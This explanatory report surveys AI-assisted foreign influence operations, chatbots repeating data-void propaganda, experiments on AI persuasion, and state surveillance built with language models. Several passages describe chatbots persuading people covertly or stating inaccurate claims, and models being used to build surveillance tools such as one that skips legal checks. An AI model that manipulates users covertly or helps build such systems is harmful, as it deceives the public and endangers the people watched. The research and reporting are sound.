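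Chinese operators also reached real news outlets in an earlier case, which OpenAI named "Sponsored Discontent". Latin American news sites published articles the operators had written with ChatGPT, often on the day they were generated. The operators probably paid for at least some of these placements, because one site labelled an article as sponsored and the operators had asked ChatGPT to translate references to receipts from a Latin American news organisation.

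### The Burke Institute

Like Dark Clark, the Russian operation that OpenAI exposed on 25 August 2026 used a false institution, the International Burke Institute, but its operators took less care over the research. The institute called itself an expert community and gave an address in Israel. Its website, registered in February 2025, listed famous scholars such as Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky as experts. The list also included at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute.

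OpenAI's investigators found that 34 of the 36 articles they sampled linked to these experts were copied from elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) cites a study of migration governance that the site attributed to an Australian professor of food science. Fortune (2026) reported that the site changed the attribution to one of the real authors after OpenAI published its findings. The institute's distinctive product was a "sovereignty index" that ranked countries and presented Russia favourably.

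The operators used ChatGPT to write posts promoting the articles on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram. They also used it to write replies to real Substack users, which usually ended by inviting them to follow the institute. They told it to remove any clue that a Russian speaker had written the posts. They did not use it for the website, where an article about Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition". "Svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages, and a German or English writer would have written "traffic-light coalition".

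Typical posts received few views. One operator had also made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey. Those channels did better, with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the whole operation at the lower end of Category Three. The company also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine their connection to the operators in Russia.

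Other Russian propagandists publish under their own names. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case called "Fish Food," in which the company banned accounts tied to Rybar, a Russian media project. The operators had used the accounts to generate posts in Russian, English and Spanish, and accounts with Rybar's own name published some of them, as Kohanets reported for the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. The operators hid the use of AI in those posts.

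### Work that developers cannot see

In October 2025, OpenAI found that an operation Anthropic had exposed earlier that year was linked to "A2Z", an actor OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. Each company had seen only part of the activity, and they could connect the parts only because both had published their findings. Nearly all the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report involved its less capable models, so they are poor evidence of what a propagandist could do with Anthropic's best model.

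When someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no developer receives logs of its use. In its June report, OpenAI noted that Chinese planning for "cyber special operations", a programme directed largely at critics of the government, emphasised locally run Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI could not explain why the data centre and tariff operators had used an American service instead, though they may just have been more careless than others. The published cases therefore overrepresent operators who used services whose developers could detect them.

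Internal documents leaked from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company closely aligned with the government's interests, give the most detailed account of a different kind of operation. Researchers at Vanderbilt University described the documents in 2025. According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, they indicate that GoLaxy uses generative AI to search social media profiles and create fake people who adapt their messages to particular audiences. One of its tools was an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. GoLaxy allegedly used its fake people before Taiwan's 2024 election and to counter opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 national security law. It had also compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders.

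If the account is accurate, GoLaxy's software wrote messages, chose whom to send them to, and adjusted them as each person responded. The staff of Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines did the last two tasks by hand, if at all. But the documents were not public, Axios could not verify them, and GoLaxy denied the claims, so the claims remain unconfirmed. DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025, a year after the Taiwanese election, so any fake people GoLaxy used in that election must have run on something else. The profiles of American politicians show that GoLaxy was interested in them, but lobbyists and embassies keep such files too, and the profiles don't show that GoLaxy ran a campaign.

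### The United States and Israel

American special operations forces have asked for a similar tool. *U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to "Suppress Dissenting Arguments"* (Biddle, 2025) describes a document in which US Special Operations Command listed technology it hoped to buy over the next five to seven years. One item was a system of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little human instruction), each with a specialised role, "to increase the scale of influence operations". The command said the information environment moved too fast for military personnel to engage and influence an audience online. It wanted a program that could "control narratives and influence audiences in real time".

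A spokesman for the command acknowledged that it was pursuing AI-enabled capabilities. He said that the Defense Department required human oversight of them and that the command's online influence work did not target the American public. Laws and Pentagon policy generally forbid the military to aim propaganda at Americans, though Americans may still see posts written for foreigners.

The document is good evidence that deployment was wanted, but no evidence that it happened. The GoLaxy papers do describe work already under way, but no outside party has authenticated them.

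No American equivalent of Dark Clark appears among the operations described here. American agencies may not use AI for such operations, or they may run them on their own networks, or the reason may be that a developer is unlikely to expose a government customer. OpenAI says it aims to disrupt "authoritarian regimes and their proxies", among other threats. A search with that aim would probably miss an American operation, so the lack of a known case is weak evidence of American restraint.

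Stoic, the Israeli firm in OpenAI's threat report of May 2024, used OpenAI's models to write and edit articles and comments for Instagram, Facebook and X, and to invent people to post them. GZERO Media's *Generative influence* reports that the firm wrote pro-Israel material about the war in Gaza, and comments on India's elections that criticised the ruling party and praised the opposition. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, banned Stoic and demanded in a letter that it stop. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign on Gaza, which the ministry denied. Israel's case is much like Iran's and China's, in that a private firm's campaign is documented but its link to the state is disputed or unproven.

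Several of these operations involved private firms. A government that hires one can deny responsibility, and the firm can sell the same service to several clients. C. Shawn Eib of Alethea, a company that detects disinformation, told Axios that generative AI had lowered the cost enough for many more firms to offer such services.

### Putting material where chatbots will find it

Propagandists can also reach people through chatbots. Many chatbots search the web before answering and pass the pages they find to the model, which writes an answer based on them. Whoever wrote those pages can therefore influence the answer without access to the model, and the user may never see where a claim came from.

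Getting chatbots to repeat a false claim works best in a data void, a topic on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. If the claim is new or obscure, journalists may not have refuted it yet, and the only pages that mention it may be those of the people who invented it. Search engines have the same problem, and in the previous decade they returned Russian state propaganda on topics that other outlets had barely covered. But a chatbot may state the claim in its own words instead of showing a list of sites as a search engine does.

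The Global Disinformation Index, which tracks disinformation websites, tried to measure the problem in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026). It questioned two models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, and collected 128 answers from each on contested or false claims. Claude repeated such a claim in 70% of its answers and Mistral in 71%.

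The researchers built their questions from known data voids, topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream outlets hardly covered, so the result does not mean that chatbots repeat Russian claims in 70% of their answers about Russia or Ukraine. The researchers also asked at least one question repeatedly, so the 128 answers cover fewer than 128 separate claims.

A chatbot could also repeat a claim without endorsing it. One question was whether Russia had captured the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says never happened. Claude answered that Russia's defence ministry had announced the capture, but that every report it had found came from Russian state media and it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral answered "Yes" without a caveat. When asked the same question eight times, Mistral gave four different kinds of answer, ranging from saying there was no evidence of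 the capture to stating flatly that it had happened.

The answers that presented a claim as true are more worrying. Of the answers that repeated a claim, 28% of Claude's and 48% of Mistral's did this, or about a fifth of all Claude's answers and a third of all Mistral's. Claude questioned or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral in 20%. Claude read more Russian sites than Mistral did, including the state outlets TASS and Sputnik, so the difference did not come from avoiding them. Claude was better at telling the user where the claim came from.

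On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video probably generated by AI appeared online. It falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that had posted it. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group that has long made fake whistleblower videos.

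The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, according to tests by NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the matter. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, argues that a claim that had been only a post gained authority when chatbots gave it as an answer. The tests do not show how many voters asked a chatbot about Talarico, and far more may have seen the video directly.

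It is uncertain whether Russian operators deliberately publish web pages for chatbots to retrieve. Brandt thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was doing this, and notes that the group may have benefited incidentally. Storm-1516 would have released the same video in the same week if it had wanted only to embarrass Talarico among human viewers. It had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, in the previous election cycle.

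GDI's example also fits the incidental explanation. Russia's defence ministry routinely announces captured villages to soldiers, Russian citizens and foreign journalists, and would do so even if chatbots did not exist. GDI says that people often create or tailor sites to spread disinformation in data voids, but such sites could be meant for search engines and human readers. An internal plan that named chatbots as the target, or a large network of sites that hardly anyone visited, would be better evidence of deliberate seeding.

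The two explanations suggest different remedies. If chatbots are getting false claims from a known set of sites, developers can block those sites. GDI tried this on Claude with a list of 191 sites. Listed sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without blocking, and for only one with it. Blocking made no clear difference to how often Claude agreed with the false claim (10 of the 34 answers in one condition and 13 in the other), though the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. If gaps in coverage are the main cause, chatbots need to tell users when they have found only a few thin sources, as many search engines already do.

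## Does AI propaganda change minds?

How much an influence operation publishes, how many people it reaches and how much it changes their views are separate questions. In 2016, a team of 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, this material reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook alone, but researchers still debate its concrete effect.

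AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce, and experiments show that AI can be very persuasive in conversation. It is much less clear whether propagandists can get many people into such conversations.

### A Russian site before and after it adopted AI

DC Weekly posed as an American news site but belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, its operators copied stories almost word for word, mainly from the American website The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Then they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023. The researchers dated the change to about 20 September because the new wording matched nothing else online and the operators sometimes published the model's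 notes by mistake. According to one note, the article favoured Republicans and Trump and portrayed Democrats and Biden negatively.

The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had dropped in the two months before the change, so the researchers used the busier months before that as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase.

The articles also covered a wider mix of topics. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the text into 28 topics and calculated each article's entropy, which is higher when an article spreads across more topics. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. Entropy measures the mix within articles better than the variety across the whole site. The operators also drew on a wider range of sources. They could now use mainstream reports, because the language model added the slant they wanted, and Russian ones, because it translated them.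 Guns and crime became more prominent, even after the researchers adjusted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

The researchers randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it, and tested them on 880 American adults. Both sets substantially increased readers' agreement with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The operators of DC Weekly thus produced more articles without a measurable loss of persuasiveness or credibility. An earlier experiment, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), also found that AI-written propaganda was about as persuasive as propaganda written by people.

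The study cannot prove that AI caused all of this, since the operators may have changed their staff or budget in the same weeks. It also did not measure how many people read the site. The operators placed more than a dozen invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption, among the rewritten news, which probably served mainly as camouflage. The survey may therefore have tested the less important articles. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated an invented story that accused President Zelenskyy of buying luxury yachts. The study does not show whether that story would have spread less on a site without AI.

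### Experiments with persuasive chatbots

Unlike a news article, a chatbot can respond to a reader's objections. In the largest test of this difference, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes to a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. Compared with a control group, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved their ratings by almost 12 points, and xAI's Grok-3 by 9. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

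Giving the models personal information about the participants added less than half a point. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model was associated with a larger gain, about 1.6 points. But two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had given them different further training. Models told to use facts and evidence achieved 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told only to be as persuasive as they could.

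The researchers also trained a scoring model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would most persuade a participant, and sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, matching the effect of an earlier version of GPT-4o. A propagandist could run Llama privately but would also have to build a private substitute for the scoring model, which was a version of GPT-4o.

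Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to use information, a fact-checking model that could search the web rated only 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Falsehood itself did not seem to help, since telling a large Llama model to fabricate information made it no more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Accuracy plausibly fell because a model pushed to produce many claims runs short of accurate ones.

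*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments run around the 2024 American presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In the three national elections, a model argued for one of the two leading candidates. The paper found that three to five rounds of conversation shifted preferences more than political advertisements typically do, and that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. But participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), unlike the targets of a covert operation.

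Techniques meant to make AI more persuasive don't always work. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither tailored messages nor interactive ones were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from 2025 on 19,145 people. Instructions to use information made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from about 20 percentage points to 11. In their first experiment, the models increased support for an immigration policy by an average of 20 points, while a campaign video increased it by 13.5. Some of the difference may come from the extra time, since the video lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation had seven turns.

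The newest models can be more persuasive than skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared them with 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and with professional canvassers. The AI moved people about 5 points more than the debaters and 6 more than the canvassers. It wrote replies of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes, whether true or false.

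A median of ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders.

Changing people's opinions is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. A conversation with AI raised signing by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. For a propagandist, getting sympathisers to protest is therefore a different task from converting opponents, and possibly an easier one.

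### From a conversation to a population

All these experiments paid people to take part in the conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion on people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot service and recruited registered voters in three American states to use it. After four weeks to get used to it, 3,160 of the voters were randomly divided into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular state payment to everyone) whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation on the same subject.

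The open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, and the eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points with the open conversation and by 1 point with the hidden persuasion. The 1-point estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, though the 0.034 effect on the full attitude scale was just statistically significant.

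The hidden message often had no chance to work. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of the treated group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings. Users with more openings heard the argument more often but did not change their views more, perhaps because a passing mention is much less persuasive than a sustained argument. The treated group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and was less willing to keep using it.

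A simple calculation shows how reach and persuasiveness combine:

people moved = people reached × shift among them.

The examples below assume a country with 10 million voters. The numbers of people reached and the half-point effect of posts are invented. The other two effects are rounded from Velez and colleagues' results.

| Method | People reached | Shift among them | People moved | Share of voters |
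|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversations with persuasive AI | 20,000 | 20 points | 4,000 | 0.04% |
| Social media posts | 2 million | 0.5 points | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Hidden persuasion by a popular chatbot | 5 million | 1 point | 50,000 | 0.5% |

The conversations are 40 times as persuasive as the posts but change the minds of fewer than half as many people. The first row also shows an immediate effect. In the debaters' experiment, roughly a seventh of the effect remained after ten months. If the same share lasted here, about 570 people would still hold the new view.

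The popular chatbot does best in the table, even though it is only slightly persuasive, because so many people use it. To use this method, a state would have to control the developer or the chatbot's instructions, which is much harder than opening fake accounts. The effect might also be smaller on a familiar subject, as the researchers chose basic income partly for the lack of firm views on it. Still, a shift of half a percent could decide a close election.

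### Why researchers disagree about the danger

The record of known operations supports the sceptics. Threat reports have mostly found that these operations reached small audiences, and the exceptions reached people mainly through news outlets or existing channels. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, concludes that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if persuasive AI worked outside experiments, its effects should be visible by now, because every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to it. Political campaigns often have no need to hide their methods, so secrecy cannot easily explain the missing evidence.

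Velez and colleagues point out that researchers have been finding since the 1950s that persuasion looks stronger in experiments than outside them. They add that their own result is about the size of the small effect that campaign advertisements have on opinions of candidates. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, recalls the exaggerated claims about Cambridge Analytica, a company that targeted voters using personal data in 2016. He argues that political views are hard to change, that people discount messages from sources they distrust, and that messages compete for attention. He worries more that careless use of AI by governments and news media will erode trust in them.

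The opposing case depends largely on methods that few operations have used and researchers have hardly tested. One is a long personal relationship, in which an AI system could pose as a friend, talk mostly about family or football, and bring up politics only when the target was ready to listen. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, counts building relationships and manipulating attention as forms of persuasion, and considers it surprisingly hard to know how good AI is at persuasion in this broad sense. The eight-week experiment is only partial evidence against this method, because its chatbot was an assistant that waited for an opening rather than creating one, as a false friend could. The operator would still have to find people willing to befriend a stranger online, and would risk losing them by pushing too hard.

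Another possibility is a swarm, a group of AI agents that have separate identities but pursue one goal and adjust to the responses they get. A swarm might influence people without a long conversation. People are more likely to believe a claim they have seen repeatedly, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* explains that older campaigns exploited this by posting the same text many times. AI can reword the claim each time, so that the posts look independent. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) warns that large numbers of bots could also make it falsely appear that everyone agrees. A reader might then keep quiet or follow the apparent majority without hearing a good argument. Experiments that measure persuasion in one conversation would miss this effect.

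The technical parts of a swarm already exist. In *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, Olejnik (2025) gave four small models eight invented political characters and had them reply to Reddit discussions. One of the four models judged whether the replies stayed in character. The process ran on ordinary computers without human judges, and the characters became more extreme when they answered counter-arguments. Their unusual consistency might help investigators detect them. But Olejnik did not test whether the replies persuaded anyone, and he describes an earlier paper on malicious swarms as a conceptual model without measurements. A swarm still needs accounts that platforms do not close and real people who read them. The Chinese operators who campaigned against American data centres planned fake characters who would support one another, but they drew almost no response.

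Chatbots that people trust as neutral largely avoid the problem of reaching an audience, because users come to them. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino 2026) describes experiments in which an AI argued with participants about topics such as the best time of day to exercise. Participants who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed it was a person, apparently because they saw no point in trying to convince a machine. This suggests that disguising an AI as a person may make it less persuasive.

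A reputation for neutrality also helps a chatbot persuade people, but is not essential. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct the economic misconceptions of 2,144 Americans. Warning participants that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. However, the chatbot was correcting mistakes, and people might resist false claims more strongly.

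Yet few people ask chatbots about politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the American midterm elections. Only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

The sceptics currently have the better case about covert operations that use fake accounts. Their case is weaker for a popular chatbot whose developer or government wants to influence its users, because even a tiny effect on each user could add up. Average effects can also understate the danger, because a false video that fools one head of state could do more harm than one that fools thousands of ordinary viewers. The Soufan Center reports that an African leader believed an AI-generated video of a military coup in France and sent it to President Macron.

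### Evidence that could settle the question

Election results and ordinary polls cannot reveal effects as small as those in the table. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points. A simple experiment would need about 157,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift in an evenly divided population. The lack of visible effects is therefore good evidence against very large effects but little evidence against small ones.

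Social media companies could help produce better evidence, because when they discover an operation, they know which real users saw the posts, how long they looked and whether they replied. Researchers could survey those users and similar users who had not seen the posts, preferably with a record of both groups' views from before the operation. A strong, lasting shift among people who had long exchanges with fake accounts would support the claim that personal conversation persuades people. If even widely seen operations left views unchanged, that would be much stronger evidence for the sceptics than low engagement figures.

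The best test of swarms would be an experiment in which volunteers use a realistic social network for several weeks, some with coordinated AI agents on it and some without. The researchers would need to measure both what participants believe and what they think other people believe.

Hidden persuasion by a popular chatbot is easier to check for because it has to appear in the chatbot's answers. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors regularly ask chatbots the same questions and look for a political shift in the answers. Such an audit could reveal a change that affected everyone, but would probably miss one that a developer applied only to selected users.

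## How do governments use AI to watch, censor and persuade their own people?

Governments could intercept phone calls, copy social media posts and film streets long before language models existed, but they could not review everything they collected. An analyst who knew the language had to decide whether each file mattered, so a state with millions of messages searched them for keywords or focused on a few suspects. A language model can translate, summarise and rank all the messages, and it can find a complaint or a plan that contains none of the keywords.

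Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office using an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The unit's dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners had a heading for anything usable as leverage. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but had not fundamentally changed whom governments target.

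### From a phone call to a name on a list

One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Mali's capital, Bamako, used the model to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the country's state intelligence service. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national mobile operators, which together serve about 25 million SIM cards. It recognises a speaker's voice across different SIM cards, so buying a new one offers little protection. It also matches people against the national biometric registry, flags users of encryption and infers secret meetings. An officer can enter any phone number, and a language model writes a dossier on its owner.

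Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. At the operator's request, the dossier component does not check for one, and it keeps the data indefinitely. Claude wrote the software but never read the calls, because a model on the intelligence service's own computers writes the dossiers. The platform kept running after Anthropic banned the consultant.

Other systems start from public posts. Anthropic found an Iranian security organisation that had analysed 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. It claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It fed its results into a central system, where each person's file held their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action". In China, a police academy student used Claude to produce a document that named ten private citizens for "control", which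 could mean stopping them from filing a petition, summoning them for coercive questioning or watching their movements.

### Why most people on the list may be the wrong people

Suppose a state applies such a system to 25 million people, of whom 2,500 are the people it is really looking for. (These may be bombers or peaceful critics; the arithmetic is the same.) The accuracy figures here are invented. Let b be the share of the population who are real targets, s the share of real targets that the system flags, and f the share of everyone else that it flags by mistake. Then

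share of flagged people who are real targets = (s × b) / (s × b + f × (1 − b)).

If the system flags 90% of the targets and 1% of everyone else, it flags 2,250 targets and about 250,000 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags are targets.

| Others wrongly flagged (f) | Targets flagged | Others flagged | Share of the list who are real targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,250 | 249,975 | 0.9% |
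| 0.1% | 2,250 | 24,998 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 2,250 | 2,500 | 47% |

This happens because the targets are rare. There are 10,000 other people for each target, so a system with even a tiny error rate wrongly flags many people. Even in the last row, where the system wrongly flags only one person in 10,000, more than half the people on the list aren't targets.

In the past, a list of 250,000 names would have been useless, because reading the files at ten minutes a name would keep 21 analysts busy for a year. A language model can read them quickly, so the state can now act on the list. But a model that rereads the same messages may repeat a mistake, for example by taking a joke for a threat. Only independent evidence, such as proof that the person was elsewhere, reliably removes innocent people from the list.

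A quoted error rate can also mean different things. +972 Magazine reported that Lavender, an Israeli army program that marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants, had a known error rate of 10%. If that means one name in ten was wrong, a list of 30,000 would contain 3,000 mistakes. If it means the program flagged a tenth of all the innocent people it checked, the innocent people on the list could easily outnumber the militants. The army bombed many of the people on the list, and sources described the human review as a "rubber stamp".

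Errors limit a government's use of AI for control only if the government cares about them. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that early versions of a police platform in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghur minority, wrongly classed some people as high risk. Police had orders to follow the platform without question. Speaking about arrests in the West Bank, an intelligence source told +972 Magazine, "Sometimes it's just a division commander who wants 100 arrests per month". A long list of names is more useful to such a commander than an accurate one.

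### China's open purchases and hidden harassment

Chinese law makes internet companies police what their users post, which has created a market for software that does it cheaply. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have all built AI censorship platforms, which they sell to smaller firms. The software screens text, images and video first and passes doubtful cases, such as satire and coded speech, to human reviewers. Ryan and colleagues examined 100 job advertisements for these reviewers from 2025. The most common salary range was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), and employers asked for qualities such as "political acumen". Reviewers also help automate their own work by reporting the software's mistakes and new slang to its engineers.

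Commercial models work poorly in Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages, which offer companies few customers. The Chinese state itself pays to develop models for these languages. In 2023 the education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. Its stated aims include building a platform for the "prevention and control" of public opinion.

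Chinese police have advertised their use of AI. In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Hangzhou announced that its "City Brain", a platform that processes data from across the city, was using it. The police of Weiyuan County in Gansu province said their DeepSeek system could analyse suspects' movements and vehicles, and many other local forces made similar announcements. Shanghai's prosecutors have a system that recommends whether to prosecute. A prosecutor who wants to drop a case against its advice has to give reasons and fill in an approval form, so the system acts as a check on prosecutors.

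Such announcements are better evidence of enthusiasm for AI than of its daily use. The central government wants AI in over 70% of key economic and governance areas by 2027, so local officials have reason to appear enthusiastic. Ryan and colleagues think these surveillance networks are still at a fairly early stage of using generative AI.

The harassment of individual critics is much less public. Most of what is known about "cyber special operations" comes from one ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who asked the chatbot to polish status reports. OpenAI says the reports mentioned 300 operators in the user's province, similar teams in others and more than 100 tactics. The teams used AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. They pressured critics both online and offline, for example by making false accusations to a critic's employer or landlord. In one case, police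 arrested and questioned a young woman suspected of posting a pro-Taiwan tweet. Operators also claimed to have spread a fake obituary of a living dissident, Jie Lijian.

OpenAI found real posts that matched several of these claims, including the obituary, but it could not confirm the staffing or most of the offline activity. By the user's own account, fewer than 150 of one unit's 50,000 posts on Western platforms received more than 300 shares or comments. That would be a poor result for propaganda, but it matters less when the aim is to wear down one person. Some of the reports described dissidents who posted less or gave up entirely.

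Hussain (2026) writes in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights demonstrations on social media and reporting them to the Chinese authorities. Anthropic found a municipal cyber police unit that used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on sensitive incidents. A state security bureau had written a manual for its own routine, which included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state.

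### Israel's model of spoken Arabic

Palestinians in the occupied territories are not Israeli citizens, but they live under the Israeli army's rule, so this section includes their surveillance. The army formed a team to explore generative AI after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. OpenAI refused to let the army's Unit 8200 install its model on an internal network. Like China's censors, the unit also found that commercial models could not read the language of the people it watched. Existing models handled only formal Arabic, which differs from everyday speech.

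The project advanced after the Gaza war began in October 2023, when language model experts from private technology companies joined the unit as reservists. One source said the unit had trained its model on 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance. Casual calls were useful for training even if they contained no intelligence, because hardly any spoken Arabic is written down online. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the unit had used material from people who weren't suspected of anything to build a tool that might later help cast suspicion on people.

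Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the model existed. The press investigation came about 28 months after ChatGPT's release. The model was still in training in late 2024, but smaller language models were already in use. Sources said these models picked out Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation or used words that suggested "troublemaking", and that the army had used them to predict who might throw stones. Officers who knew no Arabic could read intercepted messages in Hebrew and choose suspects themselves.

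The sources said the tools had significantly increased arrests, but they gave no figures, and the war would probably have raised the number anyway. Someone the software wrongly flags has little chance to object, because the army can hold Palestinians without charge for renewable six-month terms, on evidence it does not disclose. The army's spokesperson said only that professionals led a rigorous process to ensure accuracy.

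In September 2025, Microsoft responded to a separate press investigation by ending Unit 8200's access to some of the technology behind the unit's mass collection of Palestinian phone calls, according to reporting collected by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

### American immigration enforcement

Much of the evidence from the United States comes from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) AI inventory. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 35 law enforcement entries in the inventory that the department rated "high impact", meaning that the system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety.

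DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* is one entry without that label. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a language model to summarise tips from the public so that staff can find the urgent ones faster. A person still decides what to do, which may explain the lower rating. But the software influences which tips staff act on first, and a malicious tip may be as convincing as an honest one.

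An inventory can list a tool without revealing much about it. FedScoop reported that the inventory describes ELITE, made by the data company Palantir, as a tool that uses generative AI to extract information from criminal records and warrants. An investigation by the news site 404 Media, discussed in Fortune (2026), alleged that ELITE also draws on data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, argues based on 404 Media's findings that the inventory significantly understates what the product can do.

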